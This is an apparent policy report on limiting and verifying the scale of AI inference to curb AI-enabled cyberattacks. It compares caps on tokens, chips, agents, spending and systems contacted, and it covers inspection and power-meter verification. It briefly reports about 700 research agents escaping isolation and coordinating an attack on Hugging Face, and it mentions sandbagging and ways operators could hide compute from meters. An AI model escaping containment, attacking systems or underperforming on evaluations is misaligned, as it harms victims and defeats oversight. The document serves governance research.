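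The evidence for a plateau is weakest for cyberattacks. Ruiloba Portilla's data come mostly from science, mathematics and reading benchmarks, and he says they don't capture repeated sampling, which an attacker does by running many copies. In AISI's capture-the-flag tests, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. Goemans and colleagues also cite DeepSeek-V3.2 beating Gemini 3, generally the better model, on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

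A training threshold also goes out of date. Ord's February essay estimates that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about fourfold each year, partly because hardware gets cheaper and partly because methods improve. Better methods reduce the number of operations needed to reach the same ability, so each year models of greater ability fall below a fixed threshold. The AI Act deals with this by instructing the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary.

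### Five ways to measure scale

A regulator could cap the tokens that one customer uses in a month, or require a review above some number. This would treat one very long attempt and a large fleet of agents alike. But it would affect software companies and defenders who search their own code the most, because they use the most tokens. The regulator would also have to decide whether rereading counts, since most of an agent's tokens can come from rereading, which costs little.

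If a limit added inference to training compute in a single total, an attack would hardly change that total. Caparelli Piochi writes that the inference in one agent's task can far exceed the compute used to train the model, but attacks use much less inference than that. A model does roughly two operations per active parameter for each token. For gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, Ruiloba Portilla gives 5.1 billion active parameters and an estimated 4.9 × 10^24 operations of training. An attempt of 50 million tokens then takes about 5 × 10^17 operations, a ten-millionth of the training compute. A thousand agents running for thirty days, at the reading and writing speeds used earlier, would need about half a percent of the training compute.

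A token cap would also weaken every year because, at the pace AISI estimated, the best models can finish cyber tasks nearly six times as long with the same number of tokens after a year. Goemans and colleagues suggest using tokens as a warning sign instead. If a filter flags possibly dangerous content and the same customer's inference use jumps, the cloud provider could inspect selected records, unless the use fits what a verified customer is known to do. They doubt that misuse will always involve enough inference to stand out.

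**Chips and power.** Hardware is the only measure that might reach an operator who has no provider. A rule could require anyone with more than a certain number of chips to register, but it would cover weather forecasting and video generation as well as attacks, because they use the same hardware. Inference is also easy to spread over many sites, as Ord notes, so an operator could stay below the limit at each one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that most proposals for monitoring chips concern training. Monitors can currently tell training from inference by their computing patterns, but that may become harder, and those patterns don't reveal what the inference is for.

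A limit set in raw computing power would loosen over time, though more slowly than a token cap. Newer chips run more agents with the same raw computing power, so by Li's figures the limit would allow about 1.8 times as many agents after a year.

A cap on the number of agents running at once is the most direct response to the claim that the number of agents affects the scale of harm. It would slow campaigns that make long attempts against many targets, such as the one against online shops. It would also burden companies that run many agents for ordinary work, such as Abnormal AI, which runs 2.3 million email investigations a month. Better models and faster chips would both make the cap less effective, since one agent could do what ten did before. The cap also wouldn't cover the attack program in the PaperCut campaign, which wasn't an agent.

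A spending limit would be the easiest to apply, because providers already know what each customer pays. But the same sum buys very different amounts of use depending on the model. At the prices estimated earlier, $5,000 pays for 12 attempts at a simulated network by Mythos Preview or 4,200 by DeepSeek V4-Pro. A spending limit would also go out of date fastest. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a general index of model ability falls 73-fold a year, so a $5,000 limit would allow what $365,000 bought a year earlier. His other ways of averaging the same data give 27-fold and 32,000-fold, so a regulator could not set a reliable annual adjustment in advance.

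A rule could instead limit the number of outside systems that an operator's agents contact. Of the possible measures, this is the closest to the harm in a broad campaign, and it would cover the PaperCut program as well as the agents. It would also stay useful longer than the other measures, because the number of victims tried means the same thing when tokens get cheaper. The limit would burden search engines, agents that browse the web for people, and security companies that scan the internet for vulnerable machines. Regulators could reduce this burden by counting only attempts to log in or exploit a flaw, but somebody would then have to recognise those attempts. The limit also wouldn't restrict agents while they develop exploits offline, as in Heelan's experiment, because they contact no outside system until the exploit works.

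### What counts as one agent

A cap on copies needs a definition of a copy, and the law article *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses an invented case to show why that is difficult. A homeowner lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet. The assistant launches seventeen copies of itself, which consult agents built on another company's model and send out a group of cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission.

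Arbel and colleagues ask how many AI actors there were. The original assistant and its seventeen copies could be one agent, because they started out identical, or eighteen, because each had its own task and memory. The cheap agents could be separate actors or just tools of the others, and they no longer exist by the time anyone asks. AI agents have no bodies and can copy themselves, split, merge and vanish. Even a single conversation may move between chips in different places.

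They distinguish two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity ties each action to a responsible person. "Thick" identity sorts AI agents into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can impose consequences on the AI system itself. These units have to be based on goals because, if two agents care only that one of them succeeds, penalising one won't deter the other. The law should treat such a pair as a single agent.

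Under that test, the agents that attacked Hugging Face could reasonably be counted as one agent or as 700, so a cap of 100 might or might not apply. Each had its own test task, but they accepted work from coordinators, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

A regulator would probably choose a mechanical definition of an agent, such as one running process with its own record of work. Users could then easily change the count by having one agent take several targets in turn, or by running fewer agents on faster chips. The count can also rise with no increase in work, since agents that spend two-thirds of their time waiting for commands take up little hardware.

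Thin identity looks more useful for a limit. If a provider can tie all of a person's activity to that person, it can add up their tokens without counting agents. To make this possible, Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company that is run by AI agents but owned by identifiable people, with a digital certificate for every action it takes. They argue that voluntary adoption would not be enough. Even a legal mandate would do little about criminals unless websites and providers refused to deal with agents that had no certificate.

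### Three cases

The table applies each measure to the criminal who attacked more than 1,200 online shops for about $5,000, the 700 or so OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, and a state that runs a model in its own data centre. It assumes that providers record their customers' use accurately, which is a separate problem.

| Measure | $5,000 campaign | 700 agents | State with its own data centre |
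|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Depends on how the developer trained the model | Probably covers the models, perhaps only after release | Covers only models from regulated developers |
| Tested capability | Misses it once the model's files are public | Covers them, but OpenAI had switched its filters off | Misses it |
| Tokens | Misses it | Catches them only if the cap covers a developer's own tests | Misses it |
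| Chips and power | Misses it (a few servers at most) | Misses them (a small part of OpenAI's hardware) | Catches a very large site |
| Copies | Misses it (perhaps 5 to 50 at once) | Catches them only if the cap covers a developer's own tests | Misses it |
| Spending | Misses it | Misses them (no customer was paying) | Misses it |
| Systems contacted | Catches it if the rule counts break-in attempts | Catches them | Misses an attack on a few targets |
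| Capability at a stated budget | Could catch the model before release | Catches them only if the test includes many agents in contact | Covers only models from regulated developers |

A limit on scale low enough to affect the shop campaign would also stop a large amount of ordinary work, even though such limits should suit this case best because its harm came from the number of targets. The campaign cost $5,000 over three weeks, or about $240 a day, and the median OpenAI researcher used ten times that much a day in October. At DeepSeek V4-Pro's price, the whole campaign took about 400 billion tokens, which Anthropic's 30,000 internal agents probably use in half a day. Goemans and colleagues' doubt about whether misuse would stand out seems justified here.

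The attack on Hugging Face raises the question of whether a rule applies inside the developer's company. Ord writes that the EU threshold requires oversight only once a developer puts the model on the EU market, and about 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model. Ansari cites legal work by Pistillo which concludes that the Act does cover internal use, with narrow exceptions, though nobody has worked out how the duties would apply to inference there. Even a cap that did apply might not have helped, because OpenAI had deliberately launched tens of thousands of agents and would have needed an exemption from any cap in the hundreds. A limit on the number of systems contacted fits this case better, since the agents were supposed to be isolated and should have contacted none. But OpenAI had already intended that limit, and the isolation meant to enforce it failed.

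A state can ignore every measure that depends on a provider. Ansari rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on inference. Fifteen rely on technology that companies already use, but none is adequate against a deployer with a state's resources. Counting chips would reveal a very large data centre but probably not 14 racks, which can run between 2,100 and 25,000 agents. Those racks hold less than half a percent of the chips in the large data centre described earlier. Against a state, the only useful time to act may be before a capable model leaves its developer, by not publishing it or by protecting it better against theft.

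### Capability at a stated budget

Goemans and colleagues describe a shift in what developers ask about a model, from "what is the model capable of" to "what capabilities can an actor with given resources elicit over a given timespan?" A regulator could base a limit on the second question by setting a budget, a period, a type of target and a success rate. The limit would apply to any model that reached that rate against that type of target within the budget and period.

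Suppose the threshold were a cost of $1,000 per completed attack on AISI's simulated corporate network. By the earlier estimates, Mythos Preview cost about $1,400 per success in April 2026, and an updated version cost about $700 a few weeks later. The updated version would have crossed the threshold even though its name hadn't changed and it had undergone no training that a compute threshold would have detected. This rule would still apply before a model is released, so it avoids much of the problem Ord raises with regulating uses, and it partly accounts for scale. The AI Act already allows the EU to classify models by tested capability, while California would have to change its law.

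The top of the budget range is hard to test because a single run of a thousand agents for thirty days costs between $1.1 million and $16 million, and ten repeats could cost as much as $160 million. Evaluators would have to extrapolate from smaller tests. Goemans and colleagues think forecasting is more promising for gains from inference than for gains from other sources, such as better software around the model, but they accept that developers may not foresee everything users will get out of a model. No small-budget test would have shown that about 700 agents in contact with one another would attack Hugging Face.

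The choice of test target matters even more. The shop campaign succeeded with a cheap model because one shop in twelve was easy to break into. To cover that model, a rule would have to test models against weak websites, and it might then also cover a great many ordinary models. A rule that used a harder target would not cover the model used in the campaign.

A budget test could also show where to set a limit on scale. If a model becomes dangerous only above a certain budget, the provider could let anyone use it below that budget and ask those who want more to verify their identity. Caparelli Piochi's reforms are similar, in that a provider that set a lower maximum budget would have to pass a test only at that maximum. Such a limit would work against one long attempt by one customer, but it would do much less about many short attempts from separate accounts, and nothing about open-weight models.

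### The case for limiting scale, and the case against

Timing is a good argument for limits on scale. Ratings and restricted access protect people only while few others have a comparable model, and an open-weight model completed AISI's corporate network test less than four months after Mythos Preview did. Goemans and colleagues add that as the models available to everyone become more capable, more people can cause serious harm, even if only careful users have the best models. Once comparable models are widely available, the size of an attack depends mostly on how much an attacker can run.

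A cap can be worth having even if it only slows an attack. If the shop campaign had about 50 projects running at once, a cap of five would have stretched three weeks into about seven months, giving victims and researchers far longer to notice. Limits on scale can also burden legitimate users less than restricted access does. A small company checking its own website needs only a few attempts, at perhaps $10 each, and could make them without proving who it is. Providers already set rate limits for commercial reasons, so a rule could build on those.

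One argument against limiting scale of use is that the known criminal campaigns are tiny compared with ordinary use, and the attackers who would use the most compute are states that no provider can limit. Scale also matters least for a deep attack on one chosen target. Seven attempts by Mythos Preview, costing about $3,000 in total, would very probably be enough to complete AISI's network, and no plausible cap would prevent that many attempts.

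A cap would restrict defenders too, and Garfinkel and Dafoe's model shows how that could make matters worse. In the example with ten flaws, capping both sides at five units of effort would leave the attacker with 2.5 usable flaws, whereas it would have none if both sides could use ten units. If defenders fix only half of the flaws they find, the cap helps them instead. Whether a cap on everyone helps may therefore depend less on AI than on how quickly organisations install fixes. Exempting defenders would avoid the problem, but the provider would have to know which customers are defenders, and it could then refuse to serve attackers at all.

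## Whether scale of use can be checked

A limit on scale of use requires someone who can count that use. A model's developer, a cloud company that rents out chips, an inspector inside a data centre and a foreign government would each see different parts of it. Most published checking methods are meant for limits on training, and some would work much better than others for counting agents.

### The developer and the cloud provider

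A developer that serves its own model can see the most about how it is used. Its records can show which account sent each request, when, how many tokens the request used and what the text said. These records are enough to enforce a cap on tokens, and they allowed Anthropic to cut off the accounts behind the 2025 espionage campaign. Agents are harder to count than tokens because the developer has to work out which requests come from the same agent, for example by checking whether each request repeats the record of the one before. The developer also cannot see a program that an agent has written and left running elsewhere, like the one in the PaperCut campaign.

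A cloud provider sees less when the customer runs its own model on rented chips. The provider knows who pays, how many chips they rent, for how long, and how much data goes in and out, but it normally doesn't read the text the model takes in or produces. Chip-hours are only a rough guide to the number of agents, because by the earlier estimate a server with eight chips could run 17 agents that read a lot at each step or 200 that read less.

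The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes a scheme in which developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model. Cloud providers would confirm the notification before granting access to the chips, a role the board compares to banks' duty to check their customers' identities. The scheme would at first cover only large training runs, to spare smaller customers. A limit on agents would have to cover smaller customers too, because a thousand agents need only about 100 to 1,200 H100 equivalents.

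### What an inspector could establish

Two reports examine what inspectors could verify inside a data centre: *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Both mainly concern agreements between rival governments, so they assume that the operator may try to cheat.

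Inspection starts with the operator declaring how many chips it has. Inspectors then count them, look for tampering and install cameras so that none can be removed unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, because few companies make them. The UN board says that one company, TSMC, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. A verifier could also estimate a chip's location from how long it takes to answer servers in known places, but anyone who extracted the chip's private key could fake the answer.

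The inspector then limits the links between machines. Chips that train a model together have to exchange very large updates, while inference only needs to move text in and out. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast links inside the group and very slow links to everything else. A forum post, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, proposes a limit of about 100 kilobytes per second for each rack, which its writer thinks is close to the lowest possible without interfering with today's text traffic.

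Such a limit is meant to stop training, but it would also cap the number of agents. At about four bytes per token, 100 kilobytes per second is 25,000 tokens per second, enough for roughly 700 agents that each write 35 tokens per second. A rack could otherwise run 1,800 agents, by the earlier estimate. The cap would be lower for agents that read a lot of new text, but it might not affect agents whose tools run inside the same rack.

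To find out what the chips are doing, the inspector re-runs a sample of the work:

1. A device on the cables records the traffic. It can store a hash, a short code calculated from the data, which would no longer match if anyone changed the data later.
2. The operator declares which model it is running.
3. The inspector picks some of the recorded exchanges at random.
4. The operator hands over the original text and the model for those exchanges.
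5. A computer that both sides trust checks the text against the hash, runs the model again on the same input and compares the outputs.

If 1% of the outputs came from undeclared work, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. Harack and colleagues propose doing the re-running in a neutral data centre that both governments build and guard together, where neither can see the other's data.

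A mismatch doesn't prove cheating, however, because a model can generate slightly different text when it runs twice on the same input. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), four of 20 repeated runs differed from the first. *DiFR* (2025) deals with much of this variation by having both sides use the same random numbers, and reports that replaying the work detects even subtle changes to the declared set-up. The method has not been tried with speculative decoding, which providers may use to generate text faster. According to the forum post, about 1% of outputs are unexplained in current prototypes. An operator could hide undeclared outputs within that 1%.

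Cryptography could replace the re-running. The operator would produce a mathematical proof that the declared model wrote a given output, and the inspector could check it without seeing the model. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports that such proofs take minutes of computing per query for large language models. *Seal, Then Sample* needed far longer, about 13.9 hours for one inference by a model with 70 billion parameters, though checking the proof took 46 seconds. At that rate, proving the 1,900 steps in the earlier example of a 50-million-token attempt would take about three years on one machine.

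Finally, the inspector has to account for the rest of the hardware, a step the forum post calls proof of work. The inspector estimates how much computing the declared requests needed and compares it with what the servers can do. The difference is the most computing the operator could be hiding. The post suggests that the declared work would have to account for more than 95% of capacity for the check to slow a secret training effort.

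#### How much a power meter can rule out

A power meter gives a separate estimate of the leftover, because every calculation uses energy and a meter outside the chips doesn't rely on the operator's software. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden computing a perfect meter could miss. The amount is a fraction of what the machine could do if it ran the declared kind of work the whole time, and it can't exceed the smaller of two limits:

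energy limit = h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + s

time limit = γ × (1 − h)

Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses. A declared operation uses between r_low and r_high of energy, r_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation could use, and s is the slack from sources such as fans and idle power. γ is the speed of the hidden work relative to the declared work, which can be above 1 because less precise arithmetic is faster.

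The operator cheats by doing the declared work with as little energy as possible, letting the inspector assume it took more, and using the difference for hidden work. Suppose declared work fills half the machine's capacity and takes between 1 and 1.6 units of energy per operation, hidden work takes 0.6, and there is no slack. The difference of 0.6 units per declared operation then leaves enough energy for hidden work equal to 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.6, or half the machine's capacity. If hidden work runs twice as fast as declared work, the remaining time would allow hidden work equal to the full capacity. Energy is therefore the tighter limit, and the operator could hide work equal to up to half the capacity.

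On Nvidia's A100, an older chip, the hidden work could in the worst case reach 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. A specific schedule designed to fool the meter hid at least 0.41 times that capacity. If the inspector can also re-run the declared work and observe the chips' settings, the figure falls to 0.059 in the most restricted case.

Even 5.9% of the 280,000 chips in the large data centre described earlier is about 16,500 chips, enough to run roughly 34,000 to 410,000 agents. That margin might be acceptable in a treaty on training, where a violation takes a large share of the hardware, but it is too wide to detect a campaign of 50 agents or even a fleet of a thousand.

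*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a site's electricity use and looks for the regular rhythm of training, which inference lacks. Like the computing patterns mentioned earlier, electricity use doesn't show what the inference is for.

#### What exists and what is still a design

| Method | State of development |
|---|---|
| Inspectors count and film declared chips | Possible almost immediately, according to MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report, if the government concerned lets them in |
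| Chips report their location | Needs better protection against tampering |
| Slow links between racks | Possible with a year's preparation, according to the forum post |
| Re-running samples | Prototypes work on single models |
| Recording all traffic at a site | A schematic design, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) |
| Accounting for leftover capacity | Nobody has shown a version that resists cheating |
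| Cryptographic proof of each output | Works in tests, far too slow for agents |
| Neutral data centre | Construction could start now, but the security problems have no publicly known solution |

Harack and colleagues conclude that governments can't verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They think devices placed outside the chips might take only months to design and install, while new features inside chips would take several years. The UN board reports that expert estimates for the verification hardware rival states would need range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace missing technology, and that whistleblowers and interviews with staff can help to check a wide range of claims.

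Inspectors could be hard to recruit. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examines 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties. It reports that nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. It proposes relying mainly on continuous remote monitoring, using data on electricity, chip exports and patterns of use at cloud providers, and sending inspectors when something looks wrong.

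### What another state can see

A foreign government can see large buildings and their power supply without cooperation. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that 10,000 H100 equivalents draw about 10 megawatts continuously. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than that, few enough that an intelligence agency could plausibly watch them.

A thousand agents would draw only about 0.1 to 1.2 megawatts at the same rate. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres use more than 0.1 megawatts, as do many large hospitals, hotels and cold-storage warehouses, so electricity use alone can't identify a small AI site. Getting power data also requires the utility company's help, which a hostile government would not allow. Intercepting signals wouldn't reveal a large training run either, because the traffic that would show it stays on the site's internal network.

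Spies or hackers might learn more about a particular site, but Harack and colleagues doubt that they could provide reliable, continuing access to all of a rival's computing. Harack and colleagues are more pessimistic about cyber weapons. They consider robust agreements on creating such weapons infeasible, because states can develop and store them in secret and victims often can't tell who attacked them. A limit on agents agreed between rival states would face the same problem, since one side could run an attack from a small site and the other might never identify the source.

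### A total shows volume and not purpose

A regulator that knew exactly how many tokens every customer had used still wouldn't know what they had used them for. A company searching its own code for flaws and a thief searching somebody else's can run the same model with almost the same instructions. When AISI had a model attack a test copy of its own research platform, the agent did what an intruder would do, and the attack was a test only because AISI owned the target.

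Re-running samples catches the use of an undeclared model and can confirm how much the declared model was used, but it can't distinguish an attack by that model from any other inference. If an agent on a declared model breaks into an online shop, the inspector's copy will write the same commands from the same input, and the work will pass the check.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast AI inspections with chemical weapons inspections. The nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, so an inspector only has to find it. A cluster of chips can train medical models or cyber weapons, so an AI inspector has to judge what is dangerous. The researchers expect AI capabilities to change on cycles of six to 24 months, so these judgements would also need regular revision.

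Finding out the purpose means reading the text. Harack and colleagues' neutral data centre could do this without showing the text to anyone, by running an agreed test on it and releasing only the result, but someone has to write a test that recognises an attack. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* deliberately does not address which work a rule should allow. The text may also not show whether an intrusion is legitimate, because that depends on who owns the target and whether they agreed to it.

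Attacks are also rare, so even a good filter can end up flagging mostly harmless agents. Suppose 100 of a million agents are attacking somebody, and a filter catches 99% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag about 10,100 agents, only 99 of which are attackers. Somebody would have to investigate them all, probably by reading customers' work or asking customers to prove that they own the systems involved. Counting the outside systems that agents contact would be less intrusive, since traffic records can show addresses without the text, but those records don't show whether the agents have permission to access the systems.

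Closer checking of how a cluster is used also reveals more secrets. Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that one cluster may serve research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes at the same time. An inspector who measures its use could learn how quickly a state can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks are. Daley expects a cycle in which states restrict access because they fear spying, the restriction leaves doubt, and opponents of an agreement use that doubt to demand more access. His example is the 1963 negotiation over a nuclear test ban, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

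Daley writes about training, where the monitor needs only a few facts about a few very large runs. Checking inference would expose more, because the records needed for this also contain the private work of millions of people and companies.

### Compute that no meter covers

The checks described so far cover providers and known data centres, but nobody has records of people who run open-weight models on their own hardware. MIRI thinks that most chips outside data centres are too weak to need monitoring for now, while Harack and colleagues warn that the best consumer graphics cards are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. This disagreement matters more for attacks than for large training runs. A few such cards can't train a leading model, but they could run many copies of a small one, and a small campaign needs only a few dozen agents.

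Users can also spread their work over several accounts or providers. Each provider then sees only part of the use, and only a shared register with checked identities would reveal the total. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes a similar system for addictive medicines in the United States, where pharmacies enter each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. Cloud providers would have to share records across national borders, because developers can get around some hardware controls by renting capacity in another country, as the UN board notes. Some attackers also use stolen computing power, and the records then point to the victim.

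States can hide whole data centres. The forum post reports that intelligence agencies have historically estimated hidden assets such as tanks and warheads with a median error of 15%. Its writer thinks chips would be easier to count, but that it would still be hard to tell whether China had moved 5% of its computing power to secret data centres. In a country with a million H100 equivalents, 5% of the computing power could run about 40,000 to 500,000 agents.

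### Scale compared with tested capability

Tested capability is generally easier to confirm than scale of use. An evaluator can test a model once before release, and other evaluators can repeat the test. Scale of use changes every hour, and a total that leaves out any use is wrong. Scher and Thiergart call monitoring all inference a difficult task for this reason. Their most promising suggestion is to secure a model so well that it can't leave a data centre, and to watch that data centre closely.

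Testing a model's abilities is easier than measuring how much it is used, especially for open-weight models. Once a developer publishes a model's files, any government can test it without asking permission, but nobody can count how many copies are running. The gap is smaller for a commercial model, because the developer already bills for tokens and can accurately count those its own customers use. A regulator could audit those billing records as it would a company's accounts.

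Tests have their own weaknesses. Scher and Thiergart name three difficulties: making sure that the evaluator has the right model, keeping the process secure for both sides, and making the test effective. A trusted execution environment, a protected area on the chip, could help with the first by showing that the tested files are the same as the deployed ones. Making the test effective is harder. MIRI wrote in 2026 that AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them, and Harack and colleagues list sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it could, among the open-ended problems. A model can also score low because its token budget is too small, as the budget experiments showed. A developer can therefore hide some capability, but it has to deceive skilled testers who work directly with the model, whereas hiding scale may only require opening several accounts.

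Tests can also be set up to reveal less confidential information. In an arrangement the UN board describes, the developer supplies the model, the evaluator supplies the questions, and an agreed program on a protected chip releases only the score. The board thinks some forms of this are already possible, though probably not secure against every state. A certified token total would reveal little by itself, and some secrets might stay protected even if the work were re-run in a neutral data centre. But a total alone doesn't show whether an attack took place, and investigating an attack means exposing customers' text.

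### Talks and proposals since October 2026

Governments have so far talked more about warnings and testing than about the amount of use. In September, the United States and China agreed to set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying in November that the two sides expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Such testing concerns what models can do rather than how much they are used. The arrangements include no means of verification or enforcement, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026).

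Later that month Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

The most relevant private proposal, Lifland's *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026), would have AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute between AI research, safety research and inference for customers. Outside auditors would check the reports, and would have to confirm that the compute they can see follows the reported split and that no other compute exists. Lifland wants to slow AI development, and his categories are too broad for counting attackers. An attack by a customer would be counted only as part of the total for customer inference,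 and the agents that attacked Hugging Face would probably have counted as internal testing. Lifland also raises a version of the purpose problem, that a company could do forbidden AI research through a model it officially serves to customers.

Plan A, a proposed US-Chinese agreement, would require chip factories, buyers and data centres to register and accept inspections. According to Astral Codex Ten, data centres that train AI would also have to publish basic information and be able to prove what code they run. The code requirement would not cover data centres that only run finished models, which are all an attacker needs. David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he is not an expert, judges in a December survey, *Recent work on AI workload verification*, that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. An agreement to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres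 down.

The United States has adopted an export rule that measures computing power by who uses it. The Commerce Department released the rule on 16 November, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide companies based in China and certain other countries with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", counted across linked data centres. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 H100 or H200 chips. By the earlier estimate, 750 H100s could run roughly 600 to 7,500 agents at once.

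Of these measures, this rule comes closest to limiting scale, but it depends on where a customer has its headquarters, not on what the customer does. A campaign like the one against online shops would fall far below the threshold. The rule does exempt one purpose, commercial recommender systems such as those online retailers use, so someone will have to check that customers who claim the exemption are running them.

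Malaysia plans a simpler check. Its trade minister announced on 12 November that data centres would have to disclose how many AI chips they import and how much electricity they use, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). The rule is partly meant to stop companies re-exporting restricted chips. The article cites the technology site Tom's Hardware, which argued that the two figures could expose discrepancies but that working out the number of chips from electricity use alone is "virtually impossible". The minister did not say whether authorities would inspect the sites.
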